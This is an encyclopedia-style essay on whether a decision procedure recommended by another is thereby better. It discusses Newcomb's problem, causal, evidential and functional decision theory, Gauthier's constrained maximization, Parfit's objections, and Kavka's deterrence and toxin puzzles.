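# If a good decision procedure recommends switching to another, is the other one better?

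## What it means for one decision procedure to recommend another

A decision procedure is a method that takes a choice situation and returns an option or a set of permitted options. Flipping a coin is a decision procedure, and so is weighing pros and cons. Decision theorists, who include philosophers, economists and statisticians, study such methods formally and argue over which of them gives a true account of rational choice. Since people have some control over how they make decisions, they can also use a procedure to choose which procedure to use. Sometimes that procedure recommends a different one. Philosophers have disagreed about whether the recommended procedure must then be better, in arguments about rational dispositions, prediction and attitudes to risk.

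For example, a clerk in a hardware shop prices large orders by rounding the price of each item and adding in her head. Her guesses are decent. One evening she uses the same rough guessing to decide whether to keep pricing orders this way. She guesses how often she is wrong, how much a mistake costs the shop, and how long it would take to key the figures into a calculator. Her rough answer is that a calculator would serve her better, so she buys one.

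It is ordinary to use one decision procedure to choose another. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) gives many examples: people adopt a firm rule, settle into a routine, leave the decision to a spouse or an expert, or toss a coin. He proposes that they choose among such strategies by trying to keep down the combined burden of deciding (time, effort, stress) and of making mistakes, though he warns that no single scale measures them all.

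Most people would add that the calculator is the better way to price an order. Let A stand for the procedure the clerk starts with and B for its successor, the procedure that A recommends adopting in its place. A procedure recommends an option when someone who applies it correctly gets that option as the answer. The reasoning then runs:

1. A is a good decision procedure.
2. A recommends adopting B.
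3. What a good procedure recommends is right.
4. So adopting B is right.
5. So B is superior to A.

This is the recommendation inference. Line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3, but line 5 follows from line 4 only with the added premise that a procedure it is right to adopt must be better than the one it replaces. That premise is the step most in dispute. Suppose a radio station pays $1,000 to any clerk who spends an afternoon pricing orders by coin toss. It may well be right for a clerk to adopt the coin toss for the afternoon, even though it is a terrible way to price orders.

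The third premise also has a problem, which depends on what "good" means. If a good procedure is one that usually gets things right, it can still get this particular question wrong. For example, a rough guess about the value of a calculator may be a bad guess. If a good procedure is one that always gets things right, line 4 is safe, but B cannot return better options than A, because A already returns the right ones. B would have to be better in some other way, such as being quicker or less likely to provoke other people.

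### Adopting a procedure as an option

Making the second premise precise requires a way to score procedures, usually expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values a result. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives the example of a patient who is 40% confident of having one illness and 60% confident of having another. The first medicine would give the patient a utility of 9 under the first illness and 3 under the second, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4. The second medicine would give 0 and 10, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the second medicine, even though there is a 40% chance that it will make things worse.

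Pettigrew applies the same calculation to decision theories instead of medicines. In this "meta decision problem", a state of the world specifies which decision the person will face, which facts will determine how the options turn out, and how the person will break a tie if a theory permits more than one option. A theory's utility in a state is the utility of the option its user would pick there. Its expected utility is the sum of its utilities across all the states, each weighted by the probability of that state.

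The clerk can do a small version of this on the back of an envelope. Suppose she thinks that 70% of her orders are simple and 30% are long, and suppose she scores each method for accuracy and speed together:

| Procedure | Simple order (70%) | Long order (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough guess | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Calculator | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

The calculator loses a point on simple orders because it is slower, but more than makes up for it on long ones. Which method scores higher depends on the mix of orders. If 95% were simple, guessing would score 9.6 and the calculator 8.95, and the two would score the same if six in seven were simple. The ranking of methods of deciding usually depends on the mix of cases in this way, so Sunstein denies that any one strategy is better in the abstract.

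The ranking also depends on the list of candidates. If the clerk guessed the simple orders and keyed in only the long ones, she would score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 and beat both rows of the table, provided that sorting the orders took her little effort. So "A recommends B" is always short for "A recommends B out of certain candidates, to a person with certain beliefs about the choices ahead." *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) includes those beliefs in its account of the advice that a decision theory gives about picking. The strategy a theory recommends depends on how likely the person thinks they are to face each decision problem.

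### What "recommends" can mean

Premise 2 is still ambiguous, because a person might take from A advice to adopt B, advice to believe that B is the true theory, or a preference for having their choices made as B would.

Adopting a procedure may involve buying a device, training a habit or signing a contract. All the consequences of doing so count, including those unrelated to the choices B later produces, such as the radio station's $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a purer case, in which a rule picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in nearly every situation, but a reliable predictor could reward exactly the agents who follow the rule and punish everyone else. A person who expected to spend their life near such a predictor would have a strong reason to adopt the rule.

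That person would have no evidence that rational choice is alphabetical. Beliefs should be based on evidence, and the predictor's rewards are not evidence about what makes a choice rational. Even if the predictor paid people for *believing* in the alphabetical rule, the payment would give them a reason to make themselves believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but no evidence that it is true. A decision procedure selects options, so advice to believe that B is true needs a further argument connecting good options to truth.

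The remaining sense concerns delegation. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, a handout for a lecture series at Oxford, asks whether the user of a theory would be happy for another user of the same theory "to choose on your behalf". His example is Verity, who maximises expected utility and gives the tennis player Paolini a one-in-three chance of winning a match. Someone will offer Verity a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, at a price she does not yet know, with all prices equally likely. She would let only another maximiser of expected utility with the same confidence in Paolini decide for her. Verity values the bet at about £3.33. A delegate who gave Paolini an even chance would pay up to £5, and Verity would expect to lose money on any purchase above £3.33.

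Delegation differs from adoption in what gets evaluated. Pettigrew sets the utility of a way of picking equal to the utility of the option it picks, so the calculation leaves out any prize for adopting the method and any pleasure in owning a new calculator. That makes a preference about delegation a much better guide to the quality of B's choices, as A's user sees them, than a decision to adopt B. In the clerk's case, all three senses of recommendation agree. Buying the calculator is worthwhile, she would rather have her prices come out as the calculator computes them, and she believes its sums. This agreement is part of why the recommendation inference looks harmless in her case.

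### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The gap appears in cases where other people react to how someone decides, and describing those cases requires more care about expected utility. Paul Weirich opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it, so they should not study. This reasoning is wrong because studying changes the chance of passing. An expected-utility calculation therefore has to use the probability of passing *if* the student studies, and rival decision theories interpret that "if" differently.

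According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the option that indicates the best results when taken as news. An EDT agent weights each result by its probability conditional on the act, which is the probability someone would assign to the result on learning that the agent had performed the act.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the option whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent treats whatever the act cannot influence as already settled, even if the agent does not know how it was settled. The focus on causal effects matters because one event can be evidence of another without causing it. Weirich points out that when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does not affect the second.

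Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure everywhere that something runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and an accurate prediction of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculate 6288 + 1048, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent treats an accurate prediction of her choice as another run of the same calculation, and asks which result would be best given everything that depends on it.

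In most daily choices an act is a sign of good results only because it causes them, and the three theories agree.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

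| Choice | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes because nothing she does now can alter the contents of the opaque box. If *q* is her probability that the million is in there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. In each column of the table, the lower row has a higher payoff than the upper row.

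An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because one-boxing is much better news about the payoff. Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditional on one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

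An FDT agent also takes one box and arrives at the same two figures, but for a different reason. The predictor used an accurate model of how she decides, so if her procedure returns "one box" now, the model very probably returned "one box" then. She does not one-box to get good news, as a second imaginary case shows. In this case, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent on the standard version of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision and her choice doesn't affect whether she has it.

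Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey of the profession, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 39% of 1,071 respondents favored two-boxing and 31% favored one-boxing, while nearly as many gave some other answer. Two-boxing was much more popular among specialists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favored it and 21% favored one-boxing.

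### What "superior" can mean

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers reliably leave with more money than two-boxers. Whether that makes their decision procedure better depends on which of four meanings "better" has in line 5.

Calling B "better" might mean only that B scores higher by A's own standards. The clerk's figures, 8.7 against 7.6, make the calculator better in this sense. The last step of the inference is then nearly trivial, because it only repeats that a user of A, with her present beliefs, ranks B higher. Someone who already doubted those beliefs learns nothing about calculators from it.

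A stronger claim is that B gives better results in these circumstances. Whether this is true depends on the shop, and the clerk may be wrong about it. If 95% of her orders are actually simple, the calculator leaves her worse off, however carefully she filled in her table. "Circumstances" can also mean either the present situation or a whole lifetime, and an example in Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) shows why this matters. A blackmailer has already threatened someone who can escape ruin by paying $1 and will never be in such a position again. A CDT agent pays, while an FDT agent refuses because blackmailers, who are good at predicting who will refuse, seldom threaten such people. The CDT agent does dramatically better from the moment of the threat, but the FDT agent may do better over a lifetime because she receives fewer threats. Schwarz treats the lifetime comparison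 as the question facing an engineer who wants to build an agent that collects as much utility as possible, and he adds that the answer depends on the environment. It would be foolish to build an FDT agent where someone is out to punish such agents.

Perhaps, then, the better procedure is the one that gives better results in most circumstances. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an online essay, proposes the natural standard that one theory is better than another to the extent that people who follow its advice end up better off. The essay concedes that this standard is ambiguous when neither theory dominates the other, and that is the normal case. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting, since a mind reader could always give $1,000,000 to people who would two-box. They restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, roughly those in which the outcome depends only on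 how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, and argue that FDT appears to win there. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists will not grant that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

I doubt that a better definition of fairness would end this argument.

 

Pettigrew points out that anyone who compares decision theories by their results must weigh good performance in some situations against bad performance in others, which is what people want a decision theory for. A CDT agent and an FDT agent can agree on every payoff and still disagree about how well each theory does overall.

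Finally, "superior" might mean that a procedure is correct about what makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. The results of following a procedure bear less directly on whether it is superior in this sense. The essay *how to not do decision theory backwards* describes the goal of decision theory as weighing the reasons for the acts one is choosing between. On that view, the wealth of one-boxers matters only if it is a reason to leave the $1,000 behind now, when the opaque box is already full or empty. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lives by following FDT, but he still thinks its recommendations are wrong in cases like the blackmail.

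The last step of the inference is hardest to defend on this reading, and Newcomb's problem shows why. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself to one-boxing if she got the chance before the prediction. Causal decision theorists can agree. As Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational even though one-boxing itself is irrational. They accept line 4, with the disposition in place of B, and that people with the disposition end up richer. But they deny that an irrational act becomes rational because it was rational to become the kind of person who performs it.

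## Gauthier's argument that a disposition worth adopting is rational to act on

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who hoped to derive morality from self-interest, thought that if it is rational to become the kind of person who performs a certain act, then the act is rational too. Those causal decision theorists deny this. Gauthier first argued for it in the article *Reason and Maximization* (1975) and worked it out at length in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

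Gauthier (1994) illustrates the problem in *Assure and Threaten* with a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crop will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested the two fields together. The neighbour will help if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, where his reputation won't follow him, and he has no particular feeling for the neighbour. Once his own crop is in, helping would take work and bring him no benefit. The neighbour can work this out too, so he doesn't help, and each farmer harvests alone.

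The farmer maximizes expected utility with every act, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. But a farmer who could be trusted to keep his word would have got the help.

### Constrained maximization

Game theorists call a situation with this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting here means backing out of the deal. The figures below are utilities for the person who chooses the row.

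| Choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/3 |

Defecting yields more in both columns. Two people who see this will both defect and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier first asked which disposition a person would do best to have. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the act with the highest expected utility. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that she cooperates if, given how likely the other person is to do the same, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, even though cooperating never gets her more than cheating would.

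Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and half the population are constrained maximizers. A straightforward maximizer gets 1/3 from every encounter, because nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 from her own kind and 1/3 from the rest, which averages 1/2. Even if her kind were rarer, she would do better than he does as long as she could meet some of them. So a straightforward maximizer who could choose his disposition would, by his own calculation, choose to become a constrained maximizer.

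Mintoff finds a problem even in this idealised case. Two constrained maximizers who will each cooperate only if they expect the other to may both wait, and nothing in their dispositions ensures that either will cooperate. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would break the deadlock, but the definition is circular. Mintoff discusses a solution by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which constrained maximizers look for a different trait, such as being ready to cooperate once the other person has. Two transparent people with that trait can each see it in the other and cooperate.

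### When constraint pays

Real people are not transparent. Gauthier supposed instead that they are "translucent", so that others can often read their dispositions but sometimes get them wrong. Whether constraint pays then depends on how often people make each kind of mistake. Keep 1 as the utility of successful cheating and 0 as the utility of falling victim to it, and let:

- *n* be the utility of non-cooperation and *c* the utility of joint cooperation, with *c* greater than *n*;
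- *r* be the share of the population that is constrained;
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate;
- *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she takes him for a cooperator and he reads her correctly, so that he cheats her.

A constrained maximizer meets one of her own kind with probability *r*. She then gets *c* with probability *p*, and otherwise *n*. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximizer, who leaves her with 0 with probability *q*, and otherwise she again gets *n*. Adding these up, she can expect

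*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by cheating constrained people. He meets one with probability *r* and succeeds with probability *q*, and in every other case he gets *n*. He can expect

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Cancelling *n* and dividing through by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n* / [*r*(*c* − *n*)].

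The first term on the right is the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting cheats, and it grows as constrained people become rarer. With *n* = 1/3, *c* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the chance of mutual recognition must be more than three times the chance of exploitation.

Suppose that constrained maximizers recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximizers exploit them 10% of the time, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. At 20% the two dispositions tie, and at 30% the straightforward maximizer does better, with about 0.43 against 0.38. If only one person in ten is constrained, recognition has to be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation for constraint to be the better disposition. So the standard theory recommends constraint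 to some people and not to others, just as the clerk's calculator was worth buying only for certain mixes of orders.

The formula also treats *r* as fixed, which is reasonable for one newcomer but odd if everybody is choosing a disposition at once. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation to the model and argues that Gauthier's case holds only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier insists people take account of one another's reasoning when deciding whether to cooperate, but lets them choose their dispositions as if everyone else's were fixed.

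Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that a third disposition, to look trustworthy and cheat whenever one can get away with it, might be best of all. Gauthier's answer was that people are too translucent to do this. Parfit grants the point because he thinks Gauthier's argument fails anyway.

### From the disposition to the act

Assume that the farmer would do best to become a constrained maximizer, and that he succeeds. His neighbour helps him. A week later the neighbour's crop is ripe, and the farmer has packed to leave for Florida. Is it rational for him to stay and help?

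Gauthier concluded that constrained maximization is the true account of rationality, and that the standard theory, which recommends adopting it, is mistaken. This is the recommendation inference, with straightforward maximization as A and constrained maximization as B. The calculation above supports line 4, that adopting B is right, but it doesn't support line 5.

Gauthier's argument relied on the premise that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, "surely her choices are also rational". Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle and points out that, taken alone, it only requires our judgments of the disposition and of the choices to agree. A defender of the standard theory can make them agree by judging the acts first and counting a disposition as rational, in one sense, when it leads to rational acts. The farmer's trustworthiness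 is then profitable but not rational. Gauthier needs the further claim that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is.

The poor results of straightforward maximizers do not support that claim, because the standard theory does not recommend being one when that does more harm than good. Acquiring a disposition is itself an act, and the theory tells the farmer to acquire the one that benefits him. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor is not to blame. Gauthier and the standard theorist give the farmer the same advice about what kind of person to become, and disagree only about how to describe what he does in the neighbour's field.

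### Kagan's dilemma

In its original form, Gauthier's argument used the standard theory as a premise. It held that people should start by accepting that theory, find that it recommends believing a different one, and conclude that the different one is true. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit reports an objection that the American philosopher Shelly Kagan sent him in a letter. Kagan argued that the recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's theory, whether the standard theory is true or false. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two contradict each other about acts such as the farmer's. If the standard theory is false, Gauthier's may be true, but the advice of a false theory is no reason to think so.

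The dilemma applies to standards of rightness, which are claims and can contradict one another, but not to decision procedures as such. The clerk's guesswork was neither true nor false, and she could consistently think her guesses good enough to show that a calculator would be better. The dilemma does apply to Gauthier's argument, because he wanted a conclusion about what makes an act rational.

Its second half needs more argument, because a false theory can still be excellent evidence. Newtonian mechanics is false, but engineers still use it to send spacecraft to other planets. Similarly, if someone thinks that the standard theory is not strictly true but gets the right answer about nine acts in ten, its advice would still count for a good deal.

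The standard theory implies that it is rational for the farmer to become trustworthy but irrational for him to help his neighbour once his own crop is in. Someone who thinks each verdict is 90% likely to be right should be confident that the farmer did well to change his disposition, and equally confident that he is now acting irrationally. The theory's good record therefore supports adopting the disposition, but it counts against Gauthier's theory where the two theories disagree, which is over whether acting on the disposition is rational. Gauthier could reply that the standard theory is reliable about which dispositions to acquire but unreliable about acts that follow an agreement. That may be true, but he would need an independent reason to believe it, and the standard theory's recommendation to adopt the disposition cannot be that reason. Kagan's conclusion still holds, even though it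 is wrong to say that a false theory supports nothing.

According to Parfit, Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that people should accept his own theory because their lives will go better if they do. That argument needs the premise that if it is in people's interests to believe that certain acts are rational, the belief is true. Gauthier himself rejected any such premise. He imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and said that it could then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that only people called Bertie, wearing pink bow ties, can act rationally. The premise also fails without a demon, because one person may benefit from a belief and another from its opposite, and the two beliefs can't both be true.

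The demon's reward, like the payment for believing in the alphabetical rule, is only a practical reason for accepting a theory, a benefit of believing it. An epistemic reason is a fact that makes the theory more likely to be true. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit describes a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is well. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, because he would stop believing he was well if he remembered it. The benefits of constrained maximization are also a practical reason. They might justify a farmer in hiring a hypnotist to persuade him that helping is rational.

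Gauthier has one other possible reply to Kagan's dilemma, which is to claim that rationality consists in acting from a profitable disposition. This claim relies on neither the standard theory nor the idea that useful beliefs are true, so the dilemma does not apply to it. But the claim still needs support, and it has to give believable answers in particular cases.

### The robbery and the coconut

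Parfit's first case builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe within five minutes, or he will start shooting the man's children. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. Threats are useless against him now, and the robber's best course is to run.

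On any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug. The question is whether his drugged acts are rational too. In Parfit's example, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier objected that this crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Being mad then still helps the man, even though burning the manuscripts doesn't. Gauthier's theory still implies that the burning is rational, because it comes from a state that benefits the man.

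Gauthier accepted this result. He suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in the debate, so the oddness of the verdict did not matter much. Parfit answers that stipulating a meaning would make the theory trivial, and that Gauthier wanted to correct people's ordinary ideas about rationality, which he can't do by redefining the word. Parfit seems right, because if "rational" just means "produced by a profitable disposition", the standard theorist can accept Gauthier's claims and still think that the man has no reason to burn his manuscripts.

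The second case forced Gauthier to revise his theory. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and a fixed disposition to carry out his threats, and he tries to use these to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores every threat, whatever the consequences, because threatening such a person is pointless. He becomes a threat-ignorer, but the man with the bomb then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

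Gauthier's early statements imply the principle Parfit labels (A), that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The threat-ignorer acquired his disposition in that belief, so by (A) it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first stood by this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved."

Gauthier later moved to principle (B), that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to think that acquiring it *did* make one's life go better. A man about to die for refusing to hand over a coconut no longer has that reason, so (B) no longer supports his refusal. Parfit responds by supposing that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has then been worth having on the whole, even if it kills him today, so (B) again makes it rational to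 keep the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier has to agree that it would now be rational for the man to get rid of the disposition if he could. It is hard to see why it should still be rational for him to die by acting on a disposition that he ought to drop.

Principle (C) avoids all this by referring only to the present. Under (C), it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to think that having it is making one's life go better now, so the threat-ignorer can rationally hand over his coconut. But (C) doesn't serve Gauthier's purpose. Trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements, because it gets them admitted, but it often doesn't benefit them when they have to do their part. If the farmer can slip away to Florida without harming his prospects, the best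 disposition for him to have that morning is a straightforwardly selfish one, and under (C) it is rational to act on it. (C) also fails to solve the case of the burning manuscripts, because the madness is beneficial while they burn.

Gauthier might say that a truly trustworthy person can't shed the disposition at the last moment. Parfit replies that this is irrelevant. If the threat-ignorer finds that he cannot bring himself to give up the coconut, that may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make his death a rational choice.

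Each principle gives the wrong result in one of the two cases. Under (A) and (B), the farmer keeps his promise but a man dies over a coconut, while (C) has the opposite result in both cases. Gauthier needs past benefits to bind people who keep promises but not people who ignore threats, and none of the three principles distinguishes between them.

### Nuclear retaliation

Gregory Kavka described another case in which an intention is worth having but the intended act is not worth doing. An enemy is considering an attack on a nuclear power that wants only to minimize total harm. Sincerely intending to retaliate would probably deter the enemy, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only kill more people. The case assumes that the defender can't bluff, because a successful bluff would deter the enemy without a real intention to retaliate. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*,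 Kavka suggests that this might be true of a poor liar or a group that decides collectively.

Suppose that an attack does 100 units of harm, that retaliation does another 100, and that intending to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 5%. Without the intention, the expected harm is 50 units. With it, the expected harm is 10 units (5% of 200), even if retaliation is certain to follow an attack, so forming the intention is the better choice. But if an attack happens anyway, retaliating raises the total harm from 100 units to 200.

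In 1984 Gauthier argued that since it is rational to form the intention to carry out the threat, it is rational to carry it out. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) sorts the disputants by whether they accept this inference. Kavka and David Lewis judged making the threat separately from carrying it out. Gauthier and Dworkin held that a justified threat needs no second justification when the time comes to act on it.

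Gauthier defended the link by arguing that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, and if the policy works, nobody retaliates. Even where the acts are sure to follow, as with the drugged father, they are unwelcome side effects of a state that is useful for other reasons. A person can endorse the state and accept its side effects without thinking those acts rational. Parfit's argument is stronger, because in the figures above retaliation counts only against the policy, which still comes out ahead.

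*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej that starts from Gauthier's own theory. On that theory, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that is advantageous to have. A disposition to retaliate is advantageous before an attack but not afterwards, when there is nothing left to deter. The theory therefore recommends switching to a peaceful disposition after the attack and acting on it. Anyone could foresee this, so the threat would deter nobody. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) applies the same objection to promises. Once the other party has cooperated, a constrained disposition can do no more good, and it is more advantageous to be disposed to cheat.

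Gauthier could reply that the profitable disposition was one its owner would never revoke. But MacIntosh argues that the agent who cooperates is then no longer exercising rational choice, because his action is produced by a mechanism that he installed earlier and would now remove if he could.

### New preferences in place of new principles

MacIntosh's own solution keeps the standard theory and changes what the agent wants. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), he identifies two things a constrained disposition could be. It may be a mechanism that makes people cooperate against their current preferences, in which case their cooperation is not free and rational in the way Gauthier claimed. Or it may be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it, in which case they cooperate willingly but are no longer constrained, because they are doing what they most want to do.

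He recommends the second. In the table above, an agent who cooperates gets 1/3 less than she would by cheating successfully. Suppose she comes to care about keeping faith with like-minded people, and values this at 0.4. Cooperating with one of them is now worth about 1.07 to her, more than the 1 she would get by cheating. The standard theory recommended that she acquire this preference because it makes other people willing to deal with her, and it now recommends that she act on it. The objection about switching back is also weaker, because cheating after the other person has cooperated would only serve her old preferences better, and she no longer has them.

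If MacIntosh is right, the agent in Gauthier's example maximizes expected utility both before and after the change, and only her utilities differ. The example is therefore not a case of one decision procedure recommending another, and there is no second procedure that could be better.

The solution has drawbacks. MacIntosh also applies it to deterrence, and concludes that a leader who hates harm may rationally acquire a preference for retaliation and then act on it. The solution also assumes that a person's present preferences determine what it is rational for her to do, which not everyone accepts. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. The desire makes her life better on the whole, but it also drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate thinks that only happiness matters to how well her life goes, so on her view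 it is rational to keep the desire but irrational to do some of the things it leads her to do. A farmer who shared Kate's view could acquire a love of promise-keeping for good reasons and still judge that he was being irrational each time he acted on it.

### Assurances without threats

By 1994 Gauthier no longer held that retaliation was rational. *Assure and Threaten* contains a new rule, intended to show that the farmer is rational to keep his promise and that launching the missiles is irrational. The rule is that it is rational to honour an assurance if, when the time comes, one expects to do better by honouring it than one would have done by never giving it.

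Gauthier tests the rule on two promises. Someone sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he may break it. In the second case, a buyer offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50. The offer was careless, but if the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he has not lost by making it, and he should pay. Gauthier thinks the rule has to require payment here because nobody would sell to a buyer who felt free to default whenever he decided that he had offered too much.

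The farmer should help, since a shared harvest is better for him than harvesting alone. The nuclear power should not retaliate, because it has already suffered the attack that the threat was meant to prevent, and carrying out the threat would leave it worse off than if it had never made one. Rational agents can't sincerely intend to do what they know will be irrational, so they can't make such threats.

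This separates promises from threats, but MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, shows that it also rules out some profitable commitments. Suppose that another person will make it 80% likely that he cooperates first if you guarantee that you will cooperate second, whatever he does. With the utilities used earlier, the commitment is worth 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, against 1/3 for no deal. But there is a 20% chance that he defects, and you would then have to cooperate anyway, which would leave you worse off than if you had never committed yourself. The new rule therefore forbids the commitment, as Gauthier admitted, even though he had left the standard theory because its followers missed out on profitable commitments.

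The rule also looks much like principle (B), since both compare a whole stretch of life with the life one would otherwise have had. If it covered the threat-ignorer whose disposition once saved him, it would again require him to die over the coconut. Gauthier nevertheless kept the general idea. Twenty-five years after *Morals by Agreement* appeared, he still held that rational people may sometimes take less than a direct maximizer would.

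### The toxin puzzle

Kavka invented another case, which has no enemies, no neighbours and no moral pressure to keep one's word. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) gives a version in which a trustworthy billionaire offers a man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain and no other harm. A brain scanner will check his intention, and the billionaire will pay in the morning. The man doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

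Kavka argued that a rational person can't collect the million. By tomorrow afternoon the man will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference to that. He will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and he can see this tonight. Since nobody can intend to do what he believes he will have no good reason to do, the man can't form the intention, and the scanner won't detect one.

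Gauthier's solution is to compare whole courses of action. In one, the man intends to drink and does, and ends up with $1 million and a day of pain. In the other, he does neither and ends up with nothing. The first is better, so it is rational to follow it, which includes drinking. He would do even better if he formed the intention, took the money and then changed his mind, but Gauthier replies that nobody can *adopt* that as a plan, because a man who already plans to change his mind does not intend to drink.

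Levy grants that the first course is the better one but denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that we should judge the drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. Compared with not drinking, it brings a day of pain and no benefit. A rational course of action may contain an irrational act, just as rationally taking Parfit's drug may lead to burnt manuscripts. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier that rules this out.

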